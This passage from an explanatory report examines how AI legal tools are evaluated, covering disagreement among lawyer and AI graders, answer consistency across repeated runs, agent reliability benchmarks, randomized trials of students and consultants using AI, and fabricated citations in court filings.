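
The first four models score about half as high in the second test, while the four OpenAI models, which rarely hallucinate, score about the same in both. GPT-6.2 Astra moves from fifth of the nine to first. The hallucination check probably explains much of this, but not all of it, because Claude Fable 5.2 hallucinates often and still scores higher in the second test. The two companies also used different judges and may have run the models with different settings.

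### Lawyers grading the same kind of work

All of these scores assume that graders can recognise good legal writing. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 51 lawyers and 30 tasks from an older Harvey benchmark. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write drafts that were excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision, completeness and depth. The lawyers alternated between scoring three drafts against an expert rubric on one task and choosing the better draft in each pair on the next.

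With the rubric, the draft intended to be better received the higher score only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. In direct comparisons, the lawyers chose it 67% of the time. Direct comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment instead of 4.7. One reason for the rubric's weak result is that both drafts received the same points in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria.

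The advantage of direct comparison may come partly from a preference for longer drafts. The draft intended to be better was also the longer one in 99% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker drafts to be longer than the excellent ones and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent drafts' share of wins in these pairs fell from 70% to 44%. The experiment can't show whether the lawyers preferred length itself or the longer versions contained more useful analysis, but it shows that a model could do better in such comparisons by writing more.

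Lawyers also disagreed with each other. More than one lawyer scored the same draft with the rubric on 206 occasions, and their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the direct comparisons, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66% of the time. Two lawyers favoured the same quality level only 55% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from the drafts, because the two usually read different drafts written to the same instructions.

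As an automated judge, GPT-5.4 agreed only weakly with the lawyers. Yang and colleagues compared how GPT-5.4 and the lawyers ranked the three levels of quality on each task. The average correlation was 0.20 when GPT-5.4 used the rubric and 0.38 when it compared drafts directly. Using the rubric, it gave the supposedly better draft the higher score only 43% of the time. It awarded these drafts more points for content but also deducted more for errors and other faults. GPT-5.4 might have judged them poorly, or these longer drafts might have contained more mistakes.

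### An automated judge against an examining committee

The disagreement was far greater in a Polish experiment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying examination for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the practical part, each model had to write a judgment on a set of facts. The official committee graded the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, using the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis.

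| Judgment written by | Committee, total out of 100 | GPT-4o, total out of 100 | Committee, use of legal provisions out of 30 | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee scored all three models below it, while GPT-4o scored them all well above it. The committee found references to provisions that don't exist and valid provisions applied to the wrong issues. Bielik, a Polish model, dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem, but its text looked professional enough to make a good first impression on the committee.

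Leniency doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's scores. Adding 50 points to every committee score would still have left Bielik's judgment far behind the others, but GPT-4o scored the three within 5 points of each other, while the committee's scores were 29 points apart. GPT-4o also ranked Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's. It is now an old model, and its scores for three texts about one case can't show how newer automated judges perform. The automated judge in Drozdov and colleagues' research test agreed with attorneys much more often, although its criteria were narrower. In PLawBench, too, the automated judge agreed with experts least on drafting.

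### How much of the spread comes from graders?

If the agreement of 0.44 among lawyers is read as a rough estimate of how much of the variance in individual drafts' scores comes from the drafts themselves, the remaining 56% comes from the graders. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the quality of the drafts would then have a standard deviation of only about 10. Some of the agreement may come from differences between tasks, in which case the graders' share within a single task would be even larger.

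Random disagreement between graders matters much less for a system's average than for the score of a single draft. In the same example, graders' errors have a standard deviation of about 11 points per draft, but only about 2 points in the average of 30 drafts if the errors are independent. Such errors could easily change which of two letters scores higher, but they could hardly explain a 15-point gap between two systems' averages.

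Consistent differences between graders don't shrink in this way. In the Polish experiment, the difference between the committee's average and GPT-4o's accounts for 93% of the variance among the six total scores. That is an extreme case. A difference in strictness doesn't distort a ranking when the same grader marks every system. A shared preference for long or polished drafts is more harmful, because it favours some systems over others.

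All-pass scores are the most sensitive to grading errors. If a judge wrongly fails just 1% of the criteria that a draft meets, with each error independent of the others, a flawless draft with 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, it would pass 30% of the time. A judge can also wrongly pass criteria that a draft fails, which lets faulty drafts through. A top score of 27% could therefore be well below or above the true share of flawless work, even if the judge is right about nearly every criterion.

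## Experiments that repeat the same task many times

If an AI model answers 100 questions about non-compete clauses once each and gets 80 right, we can't tell which of those 80 it would get right again. Distinguishing stable performance from erratic performance requires repeating the questions, often more than once. The only direct sign that a model is erratic on a task is that it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The table gives the chance that a set of runs will include both outcomes.

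| True success rate on the task | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | over 99% |
| 80% | 32% | 67% | 99% |
| 95% | 10% | 23% | 64% |

Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between many runs of a few tasks, which will catch rare lapses, and a few runs of many tasks, which gives a better idea of how common erratic tasks are. Their choices have ranged from four or five runs per task to 1,000.

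### A thousand runs of one legal task

The National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) gives a researcher's own account of an experiment with 12,000 runs. Each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4) performed each legal task 1,000 times, with settings chosen to make the answers as uniform as possible. Answers counted as consistent if they meant the same thing, so "No" and "Unenforceable" agreed. On the complex tasks, the reasoning also had to match.

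| Type of task | Consistency on complex tasks | Consistency on simpler tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis of new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research (finding and citing authorities) | below 26% | 21–75% |

Each range runs from the least to the most consistent model. The figures measure consistency, not accuracy, so a model that picked the same wrong option 1,000 times would have a perfect score.

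Much of the difference between the two columns could come from length. The simpler tasks had fewer and shorter parts, and repeated answers are less likely to match in every part when they are long. If a model's short analyses match 92% of the time, an analysis with six times as many independent parts would match 61% of the time (0.92⁶). Research that matches 75% of the time would match 24% of the time if it were five times as long (0.75⁵). These results are very close to the top figures for the complex tasks, so the models may have been just as consistent on each part of the long tasks as on the short ones.

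Length explains less of the difference between task types, because research was less consistent than analysis even on the simpler tasks. But a multiple-choice question allows only a few answers, while several precedents may support the same point of law. If two runs cite different binding cases, the answers don't match, though the lawyer in the non-compete dispute could use either one.

The small number of tasks is a bigger worry. At 1,000 runs per task, 12,000 runs cover 12 combinations of model and task, or three tasks for each model. The figures for research may therefore depend on one or two prompts. A thousand runs measure consistency on one prompt very precisely, but they don't show whether another research prompt would produce the same result. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have replaced them several times since. The experiment is good evidence that identical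 legal prompts could produce opposite conclusions, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so now.

### Close appeals, decided twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used far more questions and fewer runs in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They started from 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names, because the original decisions were almost certainly in the models' training data. They then asked three other models which party should win, 20 times per question, at a temperature of zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

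| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude was by far the most stable, nearly always giving the same answer when asked the same question again, but it matched the court only slightly more often than a coin toss would. The court's decision is an imperfect standard, because one judge on each panel disagreed with it and the judges had read much more than five paragraphs.

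The percentages in the middle column would be lower with fewer runs. Even if the 20 answers to every unstable question had split evenly, two runs of GPT-4o would have disagreed on only about 23% of the questions, and two runs of Claude on about 6%. The true rates are lower, because GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions on which only one or two answers differed from the rest.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme emphasise how weakly the three models' stability scores were correlated, at only 0.12 to 0.18. Still, all three models were unstable on 24 questions, about twice as many as chance would produce. Claude was unstable on 53 questions, and at least one other model was also unstable on 47 of them, compared with about 38 expected by chance. If one model is unstable on a question, another is therefore a little more likely to be, but a lawyer couldn't use one model's instability to predict another's.

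The experiment also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 28% of them, a smaller share than GPT-4o at a temperature of zero, even though OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, which should make its answers vary more. The margin of error was 12 percentage points either way.

A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In each pair, the model had weighed the arguments differently. In one free-speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction on advertising went further than necessary. The models that upheld the restriction on some runs found on others that it went too far. Checking an answer for legal mistakes would not have exposed this inconsistency.

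Whether the models did anything wrong is debatable. When federal judges split two to one, a good adviser would say that the case could go either way. The models in the experiment had to name a winner, so a model that slightly favoured one side could show its uncertainty only by changing its answer between runs. A client who saw only one of those answers wouldn't see the uncertainty. The questions were also closer than most real ones, because o1 had instructions to make both sides' arguments equally strong. The same models would probably have changed their answers less often on routine questions.

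### The same question in other words

Users seldom repeat a question word for word, so a model's answers also need to stay consistent when the wording changes. Some American judges and legal scholars have proposed asking models how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal text. In the non-compete dispute, a court might ask whether "competitor" covers a company that sells a different kind of medical device. The answer is useful only if it depends on the contract and the facts, not on how the judge phrased the question.

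*Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models failed this test. Subtle changes in the prompt altered their judgments, and a different question format could reverse their conclusions. The models were also poor at predicting what native English speakers thought, and training them to follow instructions helped only slightly. The poor predictions matter more for a court than the inconsistency, because a judge who wants to know what ordinary readers think can't use a model that predicts them badly, even if it always gives the same answer.

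Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes an experiment in which Carissa Chen put 100 questions of interpretation to 16 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. She ran more than 800,000 queries, or about 500 for each question and model. She found that the answers were inconsistent over time and that the models did not interpret texts the way people do.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticises the experiments scholars have offered in support of using models to interpret law, and finds their results brittle and often arbitrary. Its main argument is that supporters of AI interpretation have treated persuasive text as proof that a principled process led from the legal sources to the conclusion. Judges' opinions have authority because such a process is supposed to have produced them. The opposing answers that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected support this criticism.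 The same model could write a sound opinion for either party, so the opinion's soundness can't have decided the case.

### Are people any steadier?

Human judgment also varies. The National Law Review article cites research on American sentencing in 1986 and 1987, which found that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. A model that sometimes changes its answer might still be an improvement on human judgment.

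Research in finance and accounting suggests that AI output can be consistent across repeated runs. Julian Junyan Wang and Victor Xiaoqi Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran three OpenAI models 50 times on tasks such as classifying and summarising passages from company reports. The models were more consistent than expert human annotators, even on texts where the experts disagreed. They were almost perfectly consistent when choosing between two labels, but less so when writing text. Combining three to five runs made the results much more consistent. These findings are compatible with the legal ones, since choosing between two labels is closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to doing legal research.

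The comparison with annotators also favors the models, because repeating a prompt is like asking the same person again after she has forgotten her first answer. Disagreement between two annotators is more like disagreement between two models, which is much more common. In the appeals experiment, two runs of Claude agreed at least 94% of the time, but Claude and Gemini agreed 70% of the time. If a firm compared Claude's repeated answers with the views of two partners, it would conclude that AI was steadier than people. It might conclude the opposite if it compared two AI products with one partner's answers on two occasions.

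According to the 12,000-run study, human inconsistency tends to follow patterns linked to factors such as a judge's politics or tiredness, while a model's is random, with no identifiable trigger. On this view, using AI in legal work gives lawyers a second kind of inconsistency to manage.

The distinction is useful but too simple, because the experiments with reworded questions show that some changes in a model's answers do have a trigger. Models also have consistent tendencies. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment previously done with professional judges and students. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, as with the students, whereas sympathy did influence the professional judges. They tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, without success. A tendency that persists when the prompt changes won't show up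 as disagreement between runs, however many times a researcher repeats the task.

Random noise is sometimes the easier kind to manage. The lawyer can put her question to a model five times in a few minutes and see whether the answers agree, but she can't ask a judge to forget a case and decide it afresh. But she may know from experience that a certain judge is strict about non-competes and can plan for that, which she can't do with an answer that would have been different a minute later.

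### Agents: accuracy up, reliability barely

An agent that works through a job in many steps has more chances to act differently on each run. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026. They used the 165 validation questions from GAIA and the airline tasks from τ-bench, two of the benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' analysis. The GAIA questions require web research, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline tasks, an agent has to follow the company's rules while handling a simulated customer's request, such as a refund or a new booking. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

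Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero wherever the developer allowed that setting. To test the effect of wording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They also made the agents' tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data the agents received, and asked each agent after every task how confident it was.

The overall reliability score is the average of three parts. Consistency measures whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and cost about the same. Robustness is the share of its accuracy an agent keeps when tasks are reworded, tools fail or formats change. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues scored safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic 1% of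 the time would still have a good average score.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary by the same team, describes this as a difference between structured and open-ended work. Customer service follows a rulebook, so there are fewer ways to go wrong than in web research. The explanation is plausible, but two benchmarks can't confirm it, especially since they also differ in difficulty and in the tools the agents used. The team mentions some of these other possible explanations.

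Results differed by measure. Most agents handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but many did worse when someone merely rephrased the request. From run to run, an agent tended to choose the same types of action but in a different order, and its computing use varied widely, especially on GAIA. On the airline tasks, recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

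The confidence results are the most relevant to a user deciding which answers to check. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But their reported confidence has not become consistently better at separating successes from failures. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the wrong answers. On GAIA, confidence separated successes from failures less well for some of the newest models than for earlier ones.

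### How far the agent results can be trusted

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Another explanation is that their measure of outcome consistency gives full marks to a model that fails a task every time. If a model improves from a 10% chance of success on every task to a 50% chance, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, although any user would prefer the improved version. Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability may therefore come from models that now sometimes succeed at tasks they used to fail consistently.

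This could also explain why consistency mostly rose or fell steadily as GAIA's questions got harder, depending on the model. The team had expected it to be lowest on the medium-difficulty questions, since an agent should nearly always pass the easy ones and nearly always fail the hard ones. But a strong model whose success rate fell from 90% to 50% across the levels would become less consistent, and a weak one whose rate fell from 50% to 10% would become more consistent.

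The robustness score can hide changes too, because it compares only total accuracy. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks in their original wording and 60 after rewording, but 15 of the tasks it solves after rewording are ones it failed before. Its score is a perfect 1, even though the result changed on 30 tasks. The score shows whether rewording makes an agent worse overall, but a customer can't use it to tell whether rephrasing a request will change the answer.

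With only 26 airline tasks, a single task that changed from fully stable to a coin toss would lower outcome consistency by up to 4 percentage points. Nearly every agent looked safer and more predictable on these 26 checked tasks than on the original 50. A wrong answer key can make an agent look overconfident when it is confident and correct. Consistency did not reliably improve on the checked set, probably because an agent graded against a wrong answer key can fail in the same way on every run.

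The team lists further limits. It used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and others might produce quite different results. A language model judged the safety violations. The choice of measures was partly subjective, and a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The team also credits readers with finding a mistake in an early version's calculation of outcome consistency, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

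Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately even in very capable models. Capability guarantees reliability only if a model never fails, they say, and two equally accurate models that do fail can differ in whether their failures are stable or erratic. They accept the objection that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that always took the same steps might adapt badly to obstacles. They advise users to give less weight to any measure that conflicts with their purpose, or to leave it out.

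Zhao (2026) goes further in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, arguing that a claim about reliability has to specify the users and the conditions of use, as it does in traditional software engineering. An airline's refund agent and a lawyer's research agent could therefore differ in reliability even if they ran on the same model. A benchmark can contribute evidence if its tasks resemble the intended use or someone can justify the connection. By that standard, the 26 airline tasks provide some evidence about reliability in airline work but very little about reliability in legal work.

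### Easy questions that have to be right every time

The argument that capable models will be reliable anyway should be tested on tasks where models are already close to perfect. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published such a test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 544 short text and image prompts that most people should be able to answer. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

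The prompts come in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as an original prompt, called the seed, and three variations in wording, objects or layout. The strictest score, family pass^4, counts a family only if the model succeeds on all the variants and on repeated runs.

The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on single runs. Their strict scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, which means it failed at least once in about ten of the 136 families. All five models solved every family in at least some attempts, so none of them entirely lacked the necessary ability.

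If a model had an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on every attempt, and passing a family required correct answers on four runs of each of its four prompts, the model would pass only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The top models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. On average, about 19 of the 136 families contained an error, and roughly a fifth of the answers in those families were wrong. Those errors could come from one prompt that a model nearly always gets wrong or from occasional mistakes on all four. The strict score combines these two cases, but a developer would have to treat them differently, because the first is a gap in what the model can do and the second is erratic performance on something it can do.

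The weakest models were also the least consistent. One solved about 99% of families at least some of the time, but fewer than 19% every time. This seems to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that smaller models are often more consistent. The difference probably comes from task difficulty. A weak model can be consistent on hard tasks by always failing, but it gets many easy tasks right, so it can only be consistent on those by getting nearly all of them right.

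The researchers selected prompts that models had already failed, so the 14% of families that the top models failed is not an estimate of how often they fail at simple tasks. To qualify, a seed prompt had to cause at least one error when five models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) each tried it four times. Reviewers also kept only prompts on which a failure by a leading model would seem absurd. With 20 attempts in total, a prompt that models failed 10% of the time had an 88% chance of producing the required error, compared with 18% for one they failed 1% of the time. Prompts that models always answered correctly could not qualify. Questions that models are prone to get wrong therefore make up a much larger share of the exam than of the easy questions people ask in daily life.

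Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability. Testers looking for faults should look wherever faults are likely, while those assessing reliability should sample what users will really ask. The second approach may uncover fewer new faults but give better evidence about ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues say their exam measures the reliability floor, but they chose its prompts as if they were looking for faults. The exam works well for comparing models on known weak points and for showing that those weak points exist.

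The errors are also concentrated in visual perception, which accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text and symbols. This matters more for the lawyer with the non-compete dispute if the contract is a scanned page with handwritten changes than if it is a text file. The comparison with people also needs care, because the researchers looked for tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a lower standard than getting every version right on every attempt. Someone who had to count mugs in picture after picture would probably miscount eventually.

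## What happens when professionals use the tools

The lawyer in the non-compete dispute would correct a model's first draft of her letter to the company, discard parts of it, or use the model only to find the right clause in the contract. The quality of the letter therefore depends on both her and the model. Researchers measure the combined result with randomized trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without a tool. This makes the groups roughly alike, so the tool is the likely cause of any large difference in their work.

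### Consultants and law students with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the paper that introduced the term "jagged frontier", reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks within GPT-4's ability, such as developing ideas for new products, consultants with the model finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than those without it. The researchers also chose a task because it lay outside the model's ability. It required combining figures with interview notes, and consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Since the task was chosen this way, the result shows that AI can make skilled people worse at some work, but not how common such work is.

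In the summer of 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first trial on legal analysis, published as *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each of 59 law students watched about two hours of training videos, then completed four assignments, two with GPT-4 and two without. The professors graded the work on a four-point scale without knowing who had used the model.

| Assignment | Grade without and with GPT-4 | Standard deviation without and with | Time saved |
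|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 3.00, 3.24 | 0.56, 0.40 | 32% |
| Complaint | 3.14, 3.31 | 0.59, 0.50 | 24% |
| Employee handbook | 3.20, 3.26 | 0.41, 0.39 | 21% |
| Client memo | 2.92, 2.85 | 0.69, 0.76 | 12% |

GPT-4 saved time on every assignment, but only the contract showed a statistically significant gain in quality. For the contract, students had to put agreed terms between a homeowner and a painter into plain English. For the memo, they had to work out from four court decisions whether a client should put an allergy warning on a product.

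The small gains in quality may partly reflect the students' choices. They received a flat fee and were told to stop once the work was good enough for a supervisor, because the client wanted a low bill. A student who saved 20 minutes on a contract had little reason to spend them improving it.

### A reasoning model and a legal search tool

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two later tools in a trial first reported in 2025. They were OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Vincent AI, the product from the first Vals report, which retrieves legal sources. Each of 127 law students did two assignments unaided and two with each tool. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the six assignments as a client email, a memo for a partner, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate, an analysis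 of a complaint, and a letter about whether a covenant not to compete was enforceable. The last closely resembles the letter in the non-compete dispute.

The figures below come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

| Effect | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on the four assignments that improved | up 10–28% | up 8–15% |
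| Time, on the five assignments that got faster | down 12–28% | down 14–37% |
| Hallucinations in all the submitted work | 11 | 3 |

Most of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism. With o1-preview, students also produced better legal analysis on three of the six assignments, including some of the harder ones. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, except that students using o1-preview were more accurate on an assignment about a single supplied document, the complaint. A supervisor who judged the other assignments by how well they read could therefore have overestimated how much their accuracy had improved.

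Neither tool improved the students' nondisclosure agreements, although GPT-4 had helped most with contract drafting in 2023. The assignments differed, and the students may already have known how to write a standard nondisclosure agreement. The newer tools are unlikely to be worse at contracts in general.

The published article reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments, which is more than the averages in the table would produce. Work that is 28% better and takes 28% less time is 78% more quality per hour (1.28/0.72). Averaging each student's own ratio of quality to time could give a higher figure, because a few very fast students would raise the average considerably.

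Hallucinations were rare with both tools. Students used each on about 254 assignments, with 3 hallucinations for Vincent and 11 for the other tool. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that students using Vincent produced about as many as students with no AI. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucination, 14 independent errors would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time, so the evidence that Vincent is safer is suggestive but not firm. The rates are far below those of research products tested alone, but the students could remove a bad citation before submitting, and assignments such as the nondisclosure agreement gave them little reason to cite cases.

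Four Minnesota law professors, including Schwarcz, posted another trial in April 2026, according to Midwest Frontier AI. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that about 100 students wrote a memo synthesizing a packet of legal materials, and that those with AI did 50% to 70% better. GPT-4 had produced no such improvement on the 2023 memo, which also started from supplied sources. The comparison is loose because the 2023 memo also asked for advice to a client, but it is consistent with AI now helping with tasks it didn't help with before.

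Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes how the students then answered questions about the materials and applied them to a client's problem, all without AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who had used AI at the start did better in this later work too. They may have learned more from a clear synthesis than from struggling to write their own. The study covered only one short sequence of tasks, so it doesn't show what happens to people who use AI for years.

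### Help with finding the right passage

Some tools only help a person read. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints to assess, with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summary made no difference, and the two together saved less time than highlighting alone. Unlike a highlight, a summary doesn't show the reader where the relevant text is.

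*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built on the same principle for the Los Angeles Superior Court. A court grants a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond. The Los Angeles court's staff have about four minutes to check that a debt collector's request meets more than a dozen legal requirements. The tool recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the evidence from the case file. In a trial with 66 law students, it raised accuracy by 5 percentage points on average and cut review time by 26%.

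The gains were largest where the students had to search many pages for one fact. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment, and from 86% to 95% on the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt. It rose only from 90% to 91% on whether the collector had asked for more than its complaint claimed. In the 18 reviews where the request was excessive, students with the tool objected 17 times and students without it 11 times, but the assisted students partly offset this gain by objecting to slightly more of the valid requests. Worledge and colleagues warn that the improvement on excessive requests comes from only one or two distinct cases.

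### Does assistance make people's work more even?

Suppose three lawyers working alone would write letters that score 50, 70 and 90 points, and each gets an AI draft that scores 75. If they all keep whichever is better, the letters score 75, 75 and 90. The average rises from 70 to 80, and the standard deviation falls from about 16 to 7. The weakest lawyer gains the most and the best gains nothing. But if the draft scores 40 and they all trust it, every letter scores 40, so the spread can also narrow when the work gets worse.

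The consultants' results fit the hopeful view that AI helps weaker performers more. Those who scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by 43% with GPT-4, and those in the upper half by 17%. These percentages exaggerate the difference because they are relative to the consultants' own earlier scores, so the same gain in points is a larger percentage for the lower half. Some people in the lower half had also done unusually badly on the initial test and would have improved without GPT-4.

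Choi and colleagues also found that GPT-4 helped the weakest students most on the contract and the complaint. They tested this by using students' unaided grades on one assignment to predict their grades on another. A student who scored one grade point higher on the first assignment scored 0.66 points higher on the complaint without GPT-4, but 0.16 points higher with it.

The comparison has a design weakness because it used different assignments to predict the two groups' complaint grades. The students who wrote the complaint unaided had also written the contract unaided, so the predictor was their contract grade. For the students who used GPT-4, the predictors were their grades on the handbook and the memo, which they had written unaided. Choi and colleagues had to assume that all four assignments predict one another equally well. Their results cast doubt on that, because unaided memo grades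 barely predicted unaided handbook grades (a slope of 0.01). The weaker link with GPT-4 may therefore come from the choice of predictor.

The standard deviations, which don't depend on this assumption, also fell, from 0.56 to 0.40 on the contract and from 0.59 to 0.50 on the complaint. With about 30 students in each group, a change as large as the one on the contract would occur by chance a little less than one time in ten. On the client memo, where GPT-4 didn't improve the average, the standard deviation rose slightly. Assistance seems to even out the quality of work mainly on tasks the tool is good at, though the evidence from any one assignment is thin.

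*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), an earlier experiment using law school exams, similarly found that GPT-4 improved students' results on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. The effect depended heavily on a student's starting skill.

Assistance can also reduce differences between tasks. In the default judgment trial, accuracy ranged from 78% on the hardest requirement to 97% on the easiest for unaided students, and from 88% to 99% for assisted students. Some of this narrowing was inevitable, because accuracy on the easiest requirement could rise by only 3 points.

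### Do users notice when the tool is wrong?

In the 2023 trial, the students ranked the four assignments by how helpful GPT-4 had been, and their ranking exactly matched the ranking by gains in quality. Choi and colleagues conclude that users can tell where the model helps. But the ranking by time saved was also the same, with the contract first and the memo last. The students knew how long they had worked but not what grades they had received, so they may have ranked the assignments by how much time they had saved.

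Someone who knows that a tool is generally weak at memos still doesn't know which sentence of a memo is wrong. The consultants who did badly with GPT-4 tended to adopt its output without questioning it. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a similar problem among doctors, in a trial where 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions shown to half of the physicians, who scored significantly lower than the rest. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI.

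The students reviewing default judgments did better. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they were 1 to 3 points more accurate than the tool alone, although these differences could be due to chance. They could compare each recommendation with a quotation from the file, which is much easier than checking a diagnosis. But on every type of requirement where the tool made mistakes, they tended to accept a few mistakes that unaided students would have avoided.

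People may learn to check AI output after it has misled them. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. John and colleagues interpret the checking as a reaction to bad experiences. The cause could also run the other way, because students who check more citations will find more fabricated ones, and those who reported none may have used several without knowing it.

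### Fabricated citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the largest public record of what gets past such checks. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. It lists court decisions rather than filings, and normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

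Many of these people are not professionals. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

One lawyer who attributed false quotations to real cases headed his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the firm already had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 people. After learning that the quotations did not exist, the lawyer only removed the quotation marks, so his corrected filing still misdescribed the decisions. It seems nobody had compared the argument with the decisions, either before the first filing or after the warning. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

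In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a legal research product. The appeals court observed that errors remain possible even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. A lawyer may check the output of such a product less carefully because it searches real cases.

### Why the count gives no error rate

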